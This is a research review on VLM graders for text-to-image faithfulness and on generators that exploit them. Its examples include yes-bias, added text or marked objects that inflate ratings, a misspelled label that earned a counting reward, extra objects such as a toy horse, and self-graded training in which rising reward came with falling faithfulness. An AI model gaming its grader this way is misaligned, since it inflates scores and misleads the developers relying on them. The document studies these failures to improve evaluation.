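Zhang and Wan also generated new images for the same prompts with three random seeds, the numbers that determine a generator's starting noise. VQAScore ranked the four generators in the same order with every seed. DSG ranked PixArt-Sigma ahead of Stable Diffusion XL with two seeds (by 0.84 and 0.49 points) and behind it with the third (by 0.45). Under CLIPScore, the order of PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 1.5 changed between seeds, but their scores were never more than 0.13 points apart.

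Zhang and Wan conclude that a grader with unstable rankings should be trusted less. Their evidence is weaker than that from the brightening test, because a new seed produces a different picture, which may actually match the prompt better or worse. Human ratings would vary between seeds too. PixArt-Sigma's 0.84-point lead under DSG was also not statistically significant (p = 0.10), so a reversal with another seed is unsurprising.

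Their comparison of averages with individual prompts is more useful. With one seed, PixArt-Sigma's average VQAScore was significantly higher than Stable Diffusion XL's (87.16 versus 86.01). Yet PixArt-Sigma scored higher on only 49 percent of the prompts, and Stable Diffusion XL on 50 percent. A training run could likewise raise the average through large gains on some prompts while scores on the rest stayed flat or fell.

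### Changes that raise ratings

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, looked for image changes that raise scores. They collected 500 images from DALL-E 3, many made from prompts with some details swapped so that the images matched the original prompts poorly. They then adjusted the lighting, added borders or text, marked objects, or applied a beauty filter to pictures of people. Eight vision-language models rated the images from 0 to 5 before and after the changes.

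Adding text raised ratings most reliably. One form of added text raised every model's average rating in all five image categories, by 3 to 110 percent. LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older open model, had the largest increases, while GPT-4.1's ratings rose by 4 to 7 percent. Marking objects had a stronger effect on some models and raised GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05.

Larger models were sometimes more affected than smaller ones. Marked objects raised GPT-4.1's average rating for pictures of people by 15 percent and left GPT-4.1-mini's almost unchanged. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Hwang and colleagues report that ratings rose in 23 of the 34 combinations of change and category for GPT-4o (67.65 percent) and in 22 for GPT-4o-mini (64.71 percent). Marked objects raised GPT-4o's ratings of people by 49 percent and GPT-4o-mini's by 32 percent, but GPT-4o started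 from a much lower average, and its increase in points was smaller (0.56 against 0.75). Greater size evidently doesn't protect a grader, but these results don't show that it makes one more vulnerable.

The study's method favors finding increases. For most changes, Hwang and colleagues tried several strengths or positions and reported whichever raised the average most for each model and category. The best of 16 brightness settings would often beat the original even if brightness had no real effect. Marking objects raised 21 of the 32 averages even without such a search.

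The ratings also differ from a question-answering score. Each rating was a single number covering quality, coherence and relevance to the prompt, so a model could reasonably reward better lighting. An inflated rating isn't always less accurate. People gave the indoor scenes an average of 2.48 on a scale from 1 to 5, so GPT-4o's original 1.14 was probably too harsh. The increase would still matter in selection or training, where an altered image is compared with unaltered ones.

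Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes, but this only reduced the effect of added borders from 10.4 to 10.1 percent. Asking it to reason before rating reduced the effect to 7.4 percent.

### Real errors and harmless edits

Newer models have similar trouble telling relevant changes from irrelevant ones. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a large Qwen3.5 model. An image generator made pictures for 750 prompts and then edited them. People sorted the edits into errors, such as a blue car where the prompt asks for a red one, and changes that the prompt allows.

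With the simplest instructions, the models changed their rating after 45 to 54 percent of the real errors and after 32 to 45 percent of the harmless edits. For each model, the two rates were 8 to 14 percentage points apart. A changed rating is therefore weak evidence that the image got worse, although the size and direction of the change may be more informative. More detailed instructions led the models to detect more errors but also to react to more harmless edits.

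Showing the models both images helped them find errors. They failed to choose the original over the faulty copy in 18 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the model and instructions. But when the edit was harmless, they usually still judged one image better. Some of the real errors concerned physics or style, so the results cover more than faithfulness. The models also again gave overall verdicts instead of answering questions about atoms.

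### The tendency to answer "yes"

Many vision-language models answer "yes" too often, whatever the image shows. Researchers measure this yes-bias with pairs of questions that differ slightly in wording or in the image, so that the right answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. A model that always answers "yes" gets half the questions right but never both questions in a pair. Random guessing gets both right in 25 percent of pairs.

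Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 7B, a small model from 2023, in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*. On Winoground's captions, the model answered "yes" 95.4 percent of the time, though "yes" was correct only 50 percent of the time. It got 53.4 percent of single questions right but only 7.4 percent of pairs, far below random guessing.

"Yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions in every row of the table below. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and shares of "yes" answers.

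| Test | Answered "yes" | Wrong descriptions accepted | Correct descriptions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground (word order) | 95% | 92% | 1% |
| SugarCrepe (small changes to captions) | 92% | 85% | under 1% |
| NaturalBench (similar images) | 86% | 75% | 4% |
| POPE (absent objects that suit the scene) | 58% | 26% | 10% |
| POPE (absent objects picked at random) | 50% | 9% | 10% |
| MME (mostly general recognition) | 42% | 13% | 29% |

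The bias is strongest when a wrong description is close to a right one. LLaVA could usually detect that a random object was missing, but it accepted almost any caption with the right objects in the wrong arrangement. It would therefore misjudge images from a generator that gets the objects right but the relations between them wrong.

Chan and colleagues trace part of the problem to attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the answer. In the model's last eight layers, they took all the attention given to the opening instructions and moved it to the image and the question. On Winoground, the share of "yes" answers fell from 95 to 75 percent, and accuracy on pairs rose from 7.4 to 19.5 percent. But accuracy on MME fell from 79 to 73 percent, so the change doesn't help on every benchmark. They suggest the model normally relies on a coarse impression of its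 input, which is good enough for recognizing a landmark but not for checking a relation.

Most of this evidence comes from LLaVA models, but *VaPR* (2025) also reports a lean toward "yes" in versions of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL on NaturalBench. Extra training on preferred and rejected answers reduced this lean and tipped the models toward "no". The direction of the lean also depends on the questions. Elfatairy and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B leaned toward "no" when they asked about negated attributes and relations.

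### Yes-bias in scores that expect "yes"

Yes-bias lowers a model's accuracy on a test with balanced answers, but it raises a faithfulness score when most of the expected answers are "yes". Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *What makes a good metric?*, generated questions from COCO captions and found that "yes" was the expected answer to 99.7 percent of TIFA's yes/no questions and all of DSG's. In TIFA's multiple-choice questions, the first option was correct 94 percent of the time. A program that always answered "yes" or picked the first option would score about 97 on TIFA and 100 on DSG without looking at an image. Real photographs, scored against their own captions, averaged 83 on TIFA and 79 on DSG.

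The graders' scores fell sharply when Ross and colleagues swapped in random images, so the graders did use the images. But a language model that saw only the questions scored almost as high as the full grader did with the right images. Ross and colleagues take this as a sign that the visual step may not be strictly necessary. Training and selection still need that step, because answers based on text alone are the same for every image of a prompt and can't be used to tell which image is better.

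If the question-answering model answered "yes" to everything, correct and incorrect images would all score 100, so a generator could neither learn from the score nor exploit it. A generator can exploit the score when the answers depend on a coarse resemblance to the prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for a cat to the left of a chair, and the model answers "yes" whenever the image contains a cat and a chair. Training would then reward drawing both objects but not putting them in the right places.

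Soft scores lessen the problem when the bias shifts all probabilities upward, because the right arrangement can still get a higher probability than the wrong one.

### From an opening to a learned exploit

All these experiments show that a grader can give an undeserved score to an image that someone chose or altered, but not that a generator would learn to produce such images during training.

A model is unlikely to learn one-step brightening in training, because the brightening changes scores with no visible pattern. But choosing the highest-scoring of several finished images benefits from any lucky score, even without a pattern.

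Generators are more likely to learn to exploit a feature during training if it raises scores across many prompts. Added text raised scores across prompts for all eight of Hwang and colleagues' models, and some generators have learned to exploit text in images during training. Generators may learn even more easily to produce images that almost match the prompt and that a grader biased toward "yes" accepts, because they already make such images all the time.

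## Selecting prompts and images by score

If a developer makes several images and keeps the highest-scoring one, the average score rises even if the grader assigns scores at random, so the rise alone doesn't show that the chosen images follow their prompts better. A score from an independent grader, one not used to choose the images, is much better evidence. Selection doesn't change the generator's weights, though some methods, such as DreamSync, then train the generator on the selected images.

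### Rewriting the prompt

*Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues, 2024) introduced OPT2I, an early system that rewrites prompts to raise a faithfulness score. It makes four images from the user's prompt and averages their DSG scores. A language model (Llama-2 or GPT-3.5) receives the prompt, its score and the results for each DSG question, and writes five new wordings. OPT2I makes and scores four images for each wording, gives the language model the five best wordings so far, and repeats this for up to 30 rounds. The questions always come from the user's original prompt, so OPT2I can't make the test easier by dropping details from the prompt.

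On 185 difficult prompts from the PartiPrompts collection, the best wording scored 22.2 points (out of 100) higher than the original with one generator and 24.9 points higher with another. COCO captions started at 86.5, so they could gain at most 13.5 points, and they gained about 11.

Most of the improvement came from having many wordings to choose from. For comparison, Mañas and colleagues had Llama-2 write 150 paraphrases without seeing any scores, then kept the highest-scoring one. With the first generator, this raised the score by 19.2 points on PartiPrompts and 10.7 on COCO, or 86 and 95 percent of OPT2I's gains.

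The best of 150 wordings is also likely to be a lucky one, because each average covers only four images. If rewording had no effect and the averages varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 150 would still beat a typical wording by about 13 points. New images from that same wording would, on average, score no higher than images from any other. The reported gains are the best score found minus the starting score, so they probably include some of this luck. The user's four images may well be better than the originals, even if the new wording is no more likely to produce good images.

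Mañas and colleagues also measured realism and variety on COCO. With Llama-2, DSG and the first generator, the images as a group became slightly more similar to real photographs, and their Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) fell from 34.6 to 33.3. They covered more of the variety in real photographs, but a slightly smaller share looked realistic. These results are reassuring about image quality but don't measure faithfulness.

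In a few examples, the score did not reflect errors in the images. For "four teacups surrounding a kettle", all the optimized prompts reached a DSG score of 100 percent, but the number of teacups was wrong. For a bowl of tomatoes next to a flower, the vision-language model accepted a bouquet made of tomatoes as the flower. Mañas and colleagues warn that optimization could make such failures worse by finding prompts whose images satisfy the grader "in an adversarial way".

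They saw something close to this with another score, which averages CLIPScore over the noun phrases in a prompt and largely doesn't measure how the objects relate. In one series of rewrites, the images improved for several steps and then degenerated, with some elements heavily exaggerated, while the score kept rising. This fits the pattern of overoptimization, though it is a single example.

### Searching over images

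Many diffusion and flow models produce the same image from the same prompt and starting noise, so searching for a better image means searching for better starting noise. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares three search methods. Random search is the best-of-N selection described earlier. Zero-order search starts from one noise sample, tries others close to it, moves to the best and repeats. Search over paths adds fresh noise to partly denoised images to create variations, then keeps the most promising ones.

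They tested the methods with FLUX.1-dev on the 200 DrawBench prompts. The graders were CLIPScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic model that ignores the prompt. ImageReward was trained on human ratings to predict overall preference, including faithfulness. A fourth selector used each image's average rank under the three graders. The table shows the results of random search with 96 images per prompt. The last column gives Gemini 1.5 Flash's ratings of the selected images, from 0 to 100.

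| Selected by | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Each score rose most when it was used for selection. Selecting for either beauty or CLIPScore slightly lowered the other. Ma and colleagues, who refer to graders as verifiers, call this overfitting to a grader's biases "verifier hacking". Some of the effect is a conflict between goals, because an aesthetic model that never receives the prompt cannot judge whether an image matches it. Gemini's rating rose with every selector, but it averages five qualities, only one of which is accuracy to the prompt.

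Ma and colleagues expected the two more local methods to overfit less. With CLIPScore as the grader, zero-order search ended with a slightly higher beauty score than random search (5.72 against 5.68), but a lower Gemini rating (85.5). In these results, local search looks more like weaker optimization than a way to avoid the grader's errors.

The clearest evidence of better faithfulness comes from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for attributes, relations and counts. It checks attributes with a question-answering model and positions with an object detector, and neither was used to select the images. Choosing from 64 images with ImageReward raised the color score from 0.77 to 0.83, the texture score from 0.63 to 0.74 and the position score from 0.24 to 0.32. Choosing by the aesthetic score lowered the texture score to 0.58.

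### Selecting with a vision-language model

A vision-language model should select images better than ImageReward does when the arrangement of objects matters. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos tested this in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) with Infinity-2B, which builds an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine. Their graders included LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model further trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt. For the table, each grader chose the best of 195 images, and separate graders from a newer version of T2I-CompBench then scored the chosen image.

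| Prompts about | No selection | CLIPScore | ImageReward | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Shape | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Texture | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Position | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Number | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Complex scenes | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

LLaVA-OneVision raised the position score by 0.10, while the other two barely changed it. This fits CLIP's known weakness with relations and is good evidence that selection by a vision-language model can improve faithfulness. However, LLaVA-OneVision took half a second per image, compared with 25 milliseconds for ImageReward.

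Riise and colleagues also used beam search, which keeps a few partial images at each stage, completes several versions of each, and continues from the partial images whose completed versions score best. This raised Infinity-2B's GenEval score from 0.67 to 0.83. Its accuracy rose from 0.25 to 0.51 on positions and from 0.60 to 0.85 on counts. GenEval's object detector has its own flaws, but the search used a different grader.

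More search brought smaller gains on independent scores. One version of the search was greedy, committing to one partial image at each stage, and was guided by CLIPScore. Going from 54 to 390 images per prompt raised its CLIPScore from 0.79 to 0.85, but its ImageReward only from 1.07 to 1.08. Beam search raised ImageReward more over the same range, from 1.07 to 1.16. Neither method produced the decline that followed the peak in the invented best-of-N example, although ImageReward is only a rough measure of faithfulness.

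### Using one grader to select and to evaluate

*Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed for selection by generating many quick drafts, choosing the best and finishing only that one. When its main grader, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rated drafts on a ten-point scale, more than 80 percent of prompts had a tie for first place, and about 30 percent had at least 20 drafts sharing the top rating. *Flash-BoN* therefore has the model compare the leading drafts in pairs.

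They also measured how much the result depends on using the same grader to select the images and to score them. VQAScore rose by 26 percent when it was used to select the images, but by no more than 14 percent when a general vision-language model was used instead. ImageReward rose by 270 percent when it was used for both, a large increase partly because the starting value was only 0.33.

The next table compares absolute gains in the three studies. Ma and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev as the generator. The Infinity-2B rows come from Riise and colleagues' random search with 390 images, and the Wan2.1 rows come from Rawal and colleagues. HPSv3 is another model of human preference.

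| Generator | Score measured | Gain when that score selects | Gain when another grader selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIPScore | 0.11 | 0.03 (ImageReward) |
| FLUX.1-dev | ImageReward | 0.61 | 0.25 (CLIPScore) |
| Infinity-2B | CLIPScore | 0.09 | 0.01 (ImageReward) |
| Infinity-2B | ImageReward | 0.58 | 0.15 (CLIPScore) |
| Wan2.1 1.3B | ImageReward | 0.89 | 0.26 (VQAScore) |
| Wan2.1 1.3B | ImageReward | 0.89 | 0.32 (HPSv3) |

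When selection used a different grader, a score gained between about a tenth and two fifths as much as when selection used that score. Grader error explains only part of the difference. ImageReward scores also depend on beauty, for example, so some of the gain from selecting with ImageReward may reflect a real improvement that CLIPScore doesn't measure. But a developer who reports only the gain on the grader used for selection could easily overstate the general improvement by a factor of three or more.

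Rawal and colleagues used several graders to each select an image for the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples", then scored all the selections with ImageReward. The image ImageReward had selected got by far the highest score, even though it contained a banana. If the graders selected from the same pool, that image had to score highest, so the important part of the result is that it violated the prompt. ImageReward is a preference model and doesn't use question answering, but DSG and Soft-TIFA do, and they can also reward an image with a forbidden banana.

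The evidence in all three studies comes from automatic graders. It supports a real improvement in faithfulness where a different kind of grader confirms it, as the object detector did for positions, but it can't show how large people would judge the improvement to be.

### An agent that works with the benchmark's questions

Some newer systems receive the benchmark's pass-or-fail results while they work. *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GenRevisit, an agent that can generate an image, edit any earlier version, look up advice or submit a result. It can make at most five images per prompt. The researchers kept the image generator and editor fixed but trained the planning model, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, partly with a reward for passing more of the questions.

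On GenEval 2, a second, fixed copy of Qwen3-VL-8B answers the benchmark's questions about every new image. The planner receives the requirements, the questions, the verdict on each question and the overall Soft-TIFA score. When the planner submits, the system returns the image with the highest geometric Soft-TIFA score so far. The same score determines the benchmark result.

The agent learns more from the verdicts on particular images than from the questions, which are easy to predict from the prompt. A prompt for six lions, for example, obviously calls for a check that there are six lions. From the verdicts, the agent learns which of its images this grader accepts, including any that it accepts by mistake.

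GenRevisit scored 84.3 on GenEval 2. Its generator, Qwen-Image-2512, scored 29.0 alone, and the best earlier agent using that generator scored 71.6. Wang and colleagues rescored all 800 submitted images with the official evaluator, and no score changed by more than 0.00001 points out of 100. This rules out a calculation error. It also confirms that the agent's feedback and its final score came from effectively the same grader, so the rescoring isn't an independent check.

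To interpret such a rise, suppose 30 percent of a generator's images are correct, and the grader accepts 90 percent of correct images and 10 percent of wrong ones. An agent makes up to five independent attempts and stops at the first image the grader accepts.

| | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the selecting grader | 34% | 87% |
| Accepted by an independent grader | 34% | 66% |
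| Actually correct | 30% | 70% |

The independent grader in the table has the same error rates as the selecting grader but makes its mistakes on different images. Faithfulness more than doubles, but the selecting grader reports a final success rate of 87 percent, which is 17 points too high. If the second grader made exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would also report 87 percent and the overstatement would go undetected.

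GenRevisit made only 2.62 images per prompt on average, so lucky choices among its candidates can explain little of its 55-point rise. Most of the rise probably came from edits aimed at the questions an image had failed. Such an edit can correct the picture or make an already correct picture easier for the grader to recognize.

Both probably happened with verbs, where GenRevisit raised the score from 22.1 to 53.9. Kamath and colleagues found that Soft-TIFA is far too strict on verbs. GenRevisit's built-in advice for a chase is to show one pursuer just behind its target from the side, and to avoid a stampede toward the camera. An image that follows this advice may get a "yes" where an equally faithful frontal view would get a "no".

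GenEval provides a better check because its standard scoring relies on an object detector. GenRevisit scored 98.4 there, while Qwen-Image-2512 alone scored 74.0 in an earlier test, so errors specific to Qwen3-VL are unlikely to explain the whole improvement on GenEval 2. But 98.4 is suspiciously high for a detector that often rejects correct images. The audit's figures for the original Qwen-Image (81.4 percent passed, 92.4 percent correct) imply that GenEval accepted at most 88 percent of the correct pictures. If that rate still applied, even a perfect generator would score no more than 88. The original Qwen-Image scored 87.0 on GenEval in another test, which would raise the limit to about 94. GenRevisit exceeded both limits, which suggests that its pictures became easier for the detector to recognize as well as more faithful.

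## Training image generators on a vision-language model's answers

GenRevisit did not change its image generator's weights. Since 2023, researchers have also used several methods to train generators on the answers of vision-language models. Some of these generators followed prompts better afterwards, while others got worse as their scores rose.

### Two early cases

In 2023, Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion with a reinforcement learning method called DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization). Their grader used LLaVA, an early open vision-language model. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write text resembling the number into the picture. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Text in an image can change LLaVA's answers, so the misspelled label earned the reward meant for a picture of six turtles.

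In their main experiments on following prompts, Black and colleagues had LLaVA describe each image and based the reward on how similar the description was to the prompt. They didn't score yes/no answers, but the exploit still matters for question answering because a label that distorts a description could also distort the answer to "Are there six turtles?" They present the exploit as an example and don't report how often it occurred, so it shows that a generator can find such a trick during training, but not that generators usually do.

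DreamSync, which Sun, Fu and colleagues also introduced in 2023, had a better result. The generator made several images for each prompt. A vision-language model answered TIFA-style questions about them, and another model rated their beauty. The generator then trained on the images that did well on both, with the prompts as captions, and the cycle repeated. TIFA scores rose by 1.7 points and DSG scores by 2.9. The first model's errors can't explain the whole gain, because a different vision-language model answered the DSG questions and human raters also saw an improvement. The method also leaves little room to amplify a very rare error, because the generator only imitates the best of a handful of its own images.

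### AlphaGRPO

Newer training runs use reinforcement learning with a list of questions for each prompt. *AlphaGRPO* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained BAGEL, a single model that generates both text and images. In one version, BAGEL wrote a plan and then drew the picture. In another, it looked for mistakes in its first image and drew a corrected one. The reward was based only on the final image.

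A language model wrote the questions in advance. Some were about the content of the prompt and others about the quality of the picture, such as its textures. The model was instructed to ask about visible evidence, so "Is the coffee hot?" became "Is there steam rising from the cup?" The second question is easier to answer from an image, but it also teaches the generator that hot coffee must steam, which wasn't in the prompt.

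Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B answered the questions during training. The mark for each question was

v = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

and the reward was

r = √(mean mark for content × mean mark for quality)

The reward is the geometric mean of the content and quality marks, so a very low mark on either pulls it down, but a gain in one can still offset a loss in the other. If the content mark falls from 0.80 to 0.75 while the quality mark rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the reward rises from 0.80 to 0.82, even though the image has become less faithful by the grader's measure.

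Huang and colleagues compared this reward with a 0-to-10 rating from the same vision-language model. They also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which only makes images. The TIIF-Bench benchmark in the table has short and long versions of its prompts.

| Generator | Reward in training | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Untrained | 74.0 | 73.2 | 79.8 |
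| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Rating | 76.2 | 72.9 | 82.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Question list | 79.1 | 77.7 | 86.0 |
| BAGEL | Untrained | 75.2 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| BAGEL | Rating | 79.1 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| BAGEL | Question list | 78.9 | 79.5 | 85.1 |

Training on the question list raised all six scores, while training on the rating lowered three of them. One pair of images suggests why. For the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it", the model rated a correct and an incorrect image equally, at 0.848. Such a tie provides no signal for training that compares images within a group. When the researchers asked the model directly whether the tree partly hid the bench, the probability of "Yes" was 0.914 for the correct image and 0.592 for the incorrect one.

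The GenEval results are the best evidence of better faithfulness, because an object detector checks the images. Stable Diffusion's gain of 6.2 points is hard to attribute to the quirks of Qwen3-VL. BAGEL's gain of 1.1 points is much less convincing. In the audit by Kamath and colleagues, GenEval scored BAGEL almost 9 points below human judgment, so a drawing style that the detector recognizes slightly more easily could account for the gain. At higher resolution, the version that learned to correct its own images scored 86.1 on GenEval, slightly below the untrained model's 86.6. TIIF-Bench is a less independent check, because Huang and colleagues modeled their training prompts on its categories.

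Training with the questions about quality raised BAGEL's high-resolution score on short TIIF-Bench prompts from 76.4 to 78.7, while training without them left it almost unchanged at 76.3. Any grader may find cleanly drawn objects easier to recognize, so part of the gain may reflect better drawing rather than closer attention to the prompt.

Huang and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero but added a safeguard to the task of correcting a first attempt. A failed correction could otherwise be reinforced if the rest of its group was worse, so they assigned the lowest reward in the group to every correction that scored no higher than the first attempt. This raised the TIIF-Bench score on long prompts from 77.8 to 79.5. The rule relies on the grader's scores, so it doesn't protect against the grader's errors.

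### Arena-T2I Hard

*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) turned DSG's scoring rule into a reward for prompts from real users. Under that rule, a missing object cancels the questions about it. Gemini 3 Pro broke each of 10,000 training prompts into about 18 questions on average, and Qwen3.5-27B answered them during training.

Before training, they compared possible graders with one person's answers to 1,810 questions about 100 images. Qwen3.5-27B agreed with the person 91.9 percent of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B, from the same model family as AlphaGRPO's grader, accepted 99 percent of the correct details but also 51 percent of the wrong ones. The two better models still accepted between 15 and 19 percent of the wrong details, which leaves many errors for a generator to exploit.

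Training on the checklist alone raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's checklist score by 8 percent. It raised FLUX.1-dev's by 6.8 percent but lowered that model's score from PickScore, a model of human preference, by 2.5 percent. Ban and colleagues therefore trained on both rewards. The two have different scales, and the one that varies more would dominate a simple sum, so the researchers standardized each reward within its group, as Flow-GRPO does with a single reward, and then added the results. The combined reward raised FLUX.1-dev's checklist score by 10.5 percent, more than training on the checklist alone had, and its PickScore by 3.5 percent.

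Gemini 3 Flash, rather than the training grader, answered the questions for the next table. *Arena-T2I Hard* is also the name of a benchmark of 310 long prompts, with about 30 questions each. The rows marked "selected images" come from a DreamSync-style method that used the same checklist and PickScore to choose images for the generator to imitate.

| Generator | Training | Arena-T2I Hard | DPG-Bench |
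|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Untrained | 32.8 | 89.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Selected images | 35.1 | 89.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 35.3 | 89.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Checklist and PickScore | 40.5 | 91.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Untrained | 44.6 | 90.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Selected images | 49.2 | 91.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 46.3 | 91.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Checklist and PickScore | 52.9 | 93.5 |

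The combined reward gave the best result on both benchmarks. People also voted on pairs of images from the Stable Diffusion models. They chose the image from the model trained on the combined reward over the one from the untrained model in 425 of 760 votes (55.9 percent), a real but modest preference. Voters picked the better image overall, so the votes don't measure faithfulness alone.

In comparisons judged by Gemini 3 Flash, a plain sum of the two rewards beat the standardized reward on faithfulness, 57.2 to 42.8 percent, but narrowly lost to it overall, 48.7 to 51.3 percent. The faithfulness figures are rough, because Ban and colleagues extracted them from Gemini's written reasoning with keyword rules that failed for 30 to 40 percent of the judgments.

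### The toy horse and other side effects

In October 2026, Ban and colleagues reported on a larger effort with FLUX.2-dev, a much stronger generator, using the 182,000 checklist questions mentioned at the start. Qwen3.6-27B answered the questions, and a new preference model trained on about 5 million votes replaced PickScore in the main runs. The table shows the share of comparisons that each trained generator won against the untrained one on 1,000 prompts. Two models not used in the training judged the images on both looks and faithfulness.

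| Training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference model only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Checklist and preference model | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, plus questions about unwanted content | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, plus vetoes for known exploits | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The generator trained on the checklist alone lost almost two thirds of its comparisons. Those losses could be due to uglier pictures rather than gaming, but Ban and colleagues also show examples where the trained generator washed out detail and dropped the style or scenery the prompt asked for. A prompt with 17 questions may have only one about style, so a generator could raise its score by ignoring the style and making several objects clearer. The win rates don't show how often this happened.

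Adding the preference model improved how the images looked, but the trained generator could still add unwanted objects. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. Ban and colleagues explain that the reward can encourage extra objects because they make the requested things easier to recognize. The horse makes the vision-language model more likely to answer "yes" to a question about toys even though it contradicts the prompt, so this is gaming in the sense used here.

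A different vision-language model might not catch this. On the *Arena-T2I Hard* benchmark, the grader, Gemini 3 Flash, was independent of the training grader, but Gemini 3 Pro had written the questions for both graders. Even a perfectly accurate model would give the horse image full marks if the list had no question about extra toys. Some of the gains in the June study could therefore come from images of this kind.

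The October study added questions about unwanted content, worded so that "yes" means the image complies. One asks whether the picture is free of prominent things the prompt didn't request. When applied to every prompt, these questions made the generator leave out too much, and in one example it reduced the background to flat white. Ban and colleagues then limited the questions to prompts that leave little freedom, about 3,100 of the 10,000. This raised the win rate under Gemini 3.5 Flash from 60.5 to 64.2 percent.

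They also examined 205 of the resulting generator's failures and found two recurring exploits, which they attribute to the preference model. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, and it drifted toward photographic realism even when the prompt named an illustrator's style. To counter this, they used detectors that cancel any positive reward from the preference model when an image has one of these flaws, but add nothing when it doesn't. When they instead added the detectors' verdicts to the reward as a bonus, the win rate was 52.6 percent rather than 63.5, perhaps because the bonus gave the generator one more thing to exploit.

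The vetoes barely changed the overall win rate, but the generators trained with and without them had different strengths, and averaging their weights gave the best result. On Arena's live leaderboard, where people vote without knowing which model made each image, the averaged generator scored 69 points above FLUX.2-dev without this training, which corresponds to winning about 60 percent of direct comparisons. This is strong evidence that people prefer the images, but the votes again measure only overall preference.

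There are reasons for some caution about the automatic comparisons. Ban and colleagues ran each training setup once and reported the best of five checkpoints, which they chose using the same prompts they reported results on. On 791 other prompts, the averaged generator won 60.1 percent of its comparisons, down from 66.0 percent. The two comparison models could also give opposite results about whether training had improved a generator. When Ban and colleagues applied the June recipe to Ideogram 4, another strong generator, the trained version won 40 percent of its comparisons with the untrained version according to Gemini 3.5 Flash and 58 percent according to GPT-5.4.

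### A generator that grades its own images

Models like BAGEL can generate images and answer questions about them, so a developer can use the same model as generator and grader. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) studied this arrangement in Scale-RAE, which joins a language model to a diffusion model. In each run, Scale-RAE generated 12 images for each of 2,000 photo captions, and its language model judged whether each image matched its caption.

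The reward was the raw score for the word "Yes", before conversion to a probability. It was a soft score for the whole prompt, much like VQAScore, except that VQAScore is capped at 1. The language model received each image in the compressed form the diffusion model produces, which avoided the computation needed to convert it to pixels.

Chen and Pan tried two versions of the grader that supplied the reward. The frozen grader kept the model's original weights, while the shared grader used the weights being trained. Training never directly adjusted those weights to make the grader give higher scores, so the shared grader changed only as a side effect of changes to the generator. The two setups were otherwise the same, and neither used a KL penalty.

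In both versions the reward rose and faithfulness fell. The changes in the table are averages over five runs. The human percentages exclude ties. Three raters compared images for 100 prompts without knowing where the images came from.

| | Frozen grader | Shared grader |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GenEval score (49.5 before training) | −7.6 | −9.4 |
| Change in DPG-Bench score (76.9 before training) | −3.0 | −3.9 |
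| Variety among images for one prompt (1 = untrained) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Raters found the untrained generator more faithful | 68% | 74% |
| Raters found the untrained generator's image better made | 54% | 57% |

This is the clearest case of gaming among these runs, because it meets even the strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* and human raters confirm it. The generator was less faithful after training than before, but its images still looked normal. Raters slightly preferred the untrained generator's image quality, but the difference was not statistically significant, and in 87 percent of judgments about the frozen version they saw no distortion in either image.

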